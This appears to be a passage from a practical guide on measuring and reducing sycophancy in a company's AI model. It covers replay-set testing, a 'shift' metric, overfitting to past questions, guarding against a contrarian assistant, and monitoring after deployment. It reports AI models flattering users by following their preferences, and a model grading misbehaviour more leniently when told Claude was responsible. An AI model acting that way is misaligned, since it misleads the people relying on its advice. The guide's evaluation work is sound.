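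An independent reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the assistant's. Suppose the assistant and the reviewer each miss the best alternative in 30 percent of plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 9 percent of plans (0.3 × 0.3). If the reviewer misses it in 80 percent of the plans where the assistant did, both miss it in 24 percent (0.3 × 0.8), and the second review adds little.

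A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice of reviewer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. Shared gaps in judgment are probably a bigger problem than favoritism. The finance analyst would be a better reviewer than either model because she had already noticed the ten-week pattern. She should write down her view before she reads the assistant's.

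The evidence for these prompts comes from tests of what models write. It doesn't show that managers who use them make better decisions.

### Testing the new prompt

Anthropic couldn't separate the effect of its training scenarios from everything else that had changed. The company changing its prompt has an easier task, because it can run the same model with the old and new prompts and keep everything else the same.

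It starts with a fixed replay set of 40 past questions. The assistant answers each one ten times when the user favors the plan and ten times when the user opposes it, with each prompt. That makes 1,600 replies, but software can count the recommendations. The company then calculates how far the assistant follows the user:

shift = share favoring the plan when the user does − share favoring it when the user opposes it

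A shift of zero is ideal. A negative shift would mean the assistant tends to oppose whatever the user wants, which is also a bias.

The company must generate new replies with the old prompt rather than rely on the saved ones. Suppose it chose the 40 questions because the original replies were biased, but the assistant gives a biased reply to such questions only half the time. Even without a correction, asking all 40 again would produce about 20 biased replies, and the company could easily conclude that it had halved the problem.

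It also needs fresh questions that nobody used while writing the new prompt. These invented results show why:

| Check | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on 40 past questions | 38 points | 12 points |
| Shift on 40 fresh questions | 36 points | 22 points |
| Sound plans that the assistant advises against | 8 percent | 11 percent |
| Replies that change when the user supplies decisive evidence | 84 percent | 82 percent |
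| Reviews that an experienced manager finds useful | 81 percent | 79 percent |

The shift fell by 26 points on the past questions but by only 14 on the fresh ones. The company had kept rewriting the prompt until the past questions looked better, so some of that improvement applied only to them. If the change varies between fresh questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 percent margin is:

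1.96 × 30 ÷ √40 ≈ 9 points

The new prompt therefore seems to help by between 5 and 23 points. Asking each fresh question 100 times would not narrow that range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 questions. Once the company has used these questions to improve the prompt, it needs fresh ones for the next test.

Developers can test their corrections in a similar way. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models to resist pressure from users, then tested them with a kind of pressure absent from the training, an answer suggested in the question. The training reduced the models' tendency to follow the suggested answer by up to 17 points.

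### Checking for a contrarian assistant

The company could easily make its assistant less agreeable by making it worse. Imagine that experts who don't know the results judge 100 past plans and find 60 sound and 40 weak. Three versions of the assistant then review them:

| Version | Sound plans approved | Weak plans approved | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 35 |
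| Corrected | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 20 |
| Contrarian | 20 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 44 |

If the company counted only the weak plans each version approved, it would choose the contrarian version, which gives worse advice overall than the original. The replay set therefore needs plenty of good plans as well as cases that went wrong.

An assistant can also become stubborn, so Mohsin and colleagues define resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to stop agreeing can make it worse at changing its mind when it should.

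In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. If the team lead only insists that it was deliberate, the assistant should maintain that nobody has established the motive. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the assistant should change its view. The company can write similar pairs of cases for its own business.

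Pulipaka and colleagues also score whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings and circumstances, and whether it leaves personal decisions to the user. The assistant could acknowledge the team lead's frustration without accepting the accusation. Treating that sympathy as sycophancy would lead the company to make the assistant colder without improving its judgment.

### Once the correction is in use

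The company should now repeat its random sample of ordinary decisions. If biased advice fell from 36 of 400 decisions (9 percent) to 16 of 400 (4 percent), the drop would be 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That would be good evidence that the advice had improved, but the new prompt might not be the only cause if the developer had updated the model in the meantime.

Staff may also stop using the corrected assistant. Suppose that 30 percent of them switch to a more agreeable chatbot on their phones, which gives biased advice 15 percent of the time. The overall rate would then be:

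0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.3 percent

Most of the improvement would have disappeared, though the company's own logs would still show 4 percent. A drop in use is therefore worth investigating. Explaining the change beforehand might prevent some of the drop, since managers who know why the assistant has started raising objections may be less likely to think it is broken.

The company should also run its replay set whenever the model changes. The model can change while the product keeps its name, as when OpenAI replaced the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an updated one on October 3. If the developer offers dated versions, the company can stay on one until it has tested the next. If not, it could run the set every month. It should decide in advance what result would make it act, such as a rise of 10 points in the shift, and keep the previous prompt ready in case a new one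 causes trouble.

The company's new approval rule needs a separate check, because even a perfect prompt wouldn't show whether finance now reads large plans before anyone signs them. After six months, the company can count how many plans above $100,000 finance received before they were signed, and how many it changed. If there were 20 such plans and finance approved each within an hour of receiving it, someone should ask whether anyone read the appendix with the monthly figures.
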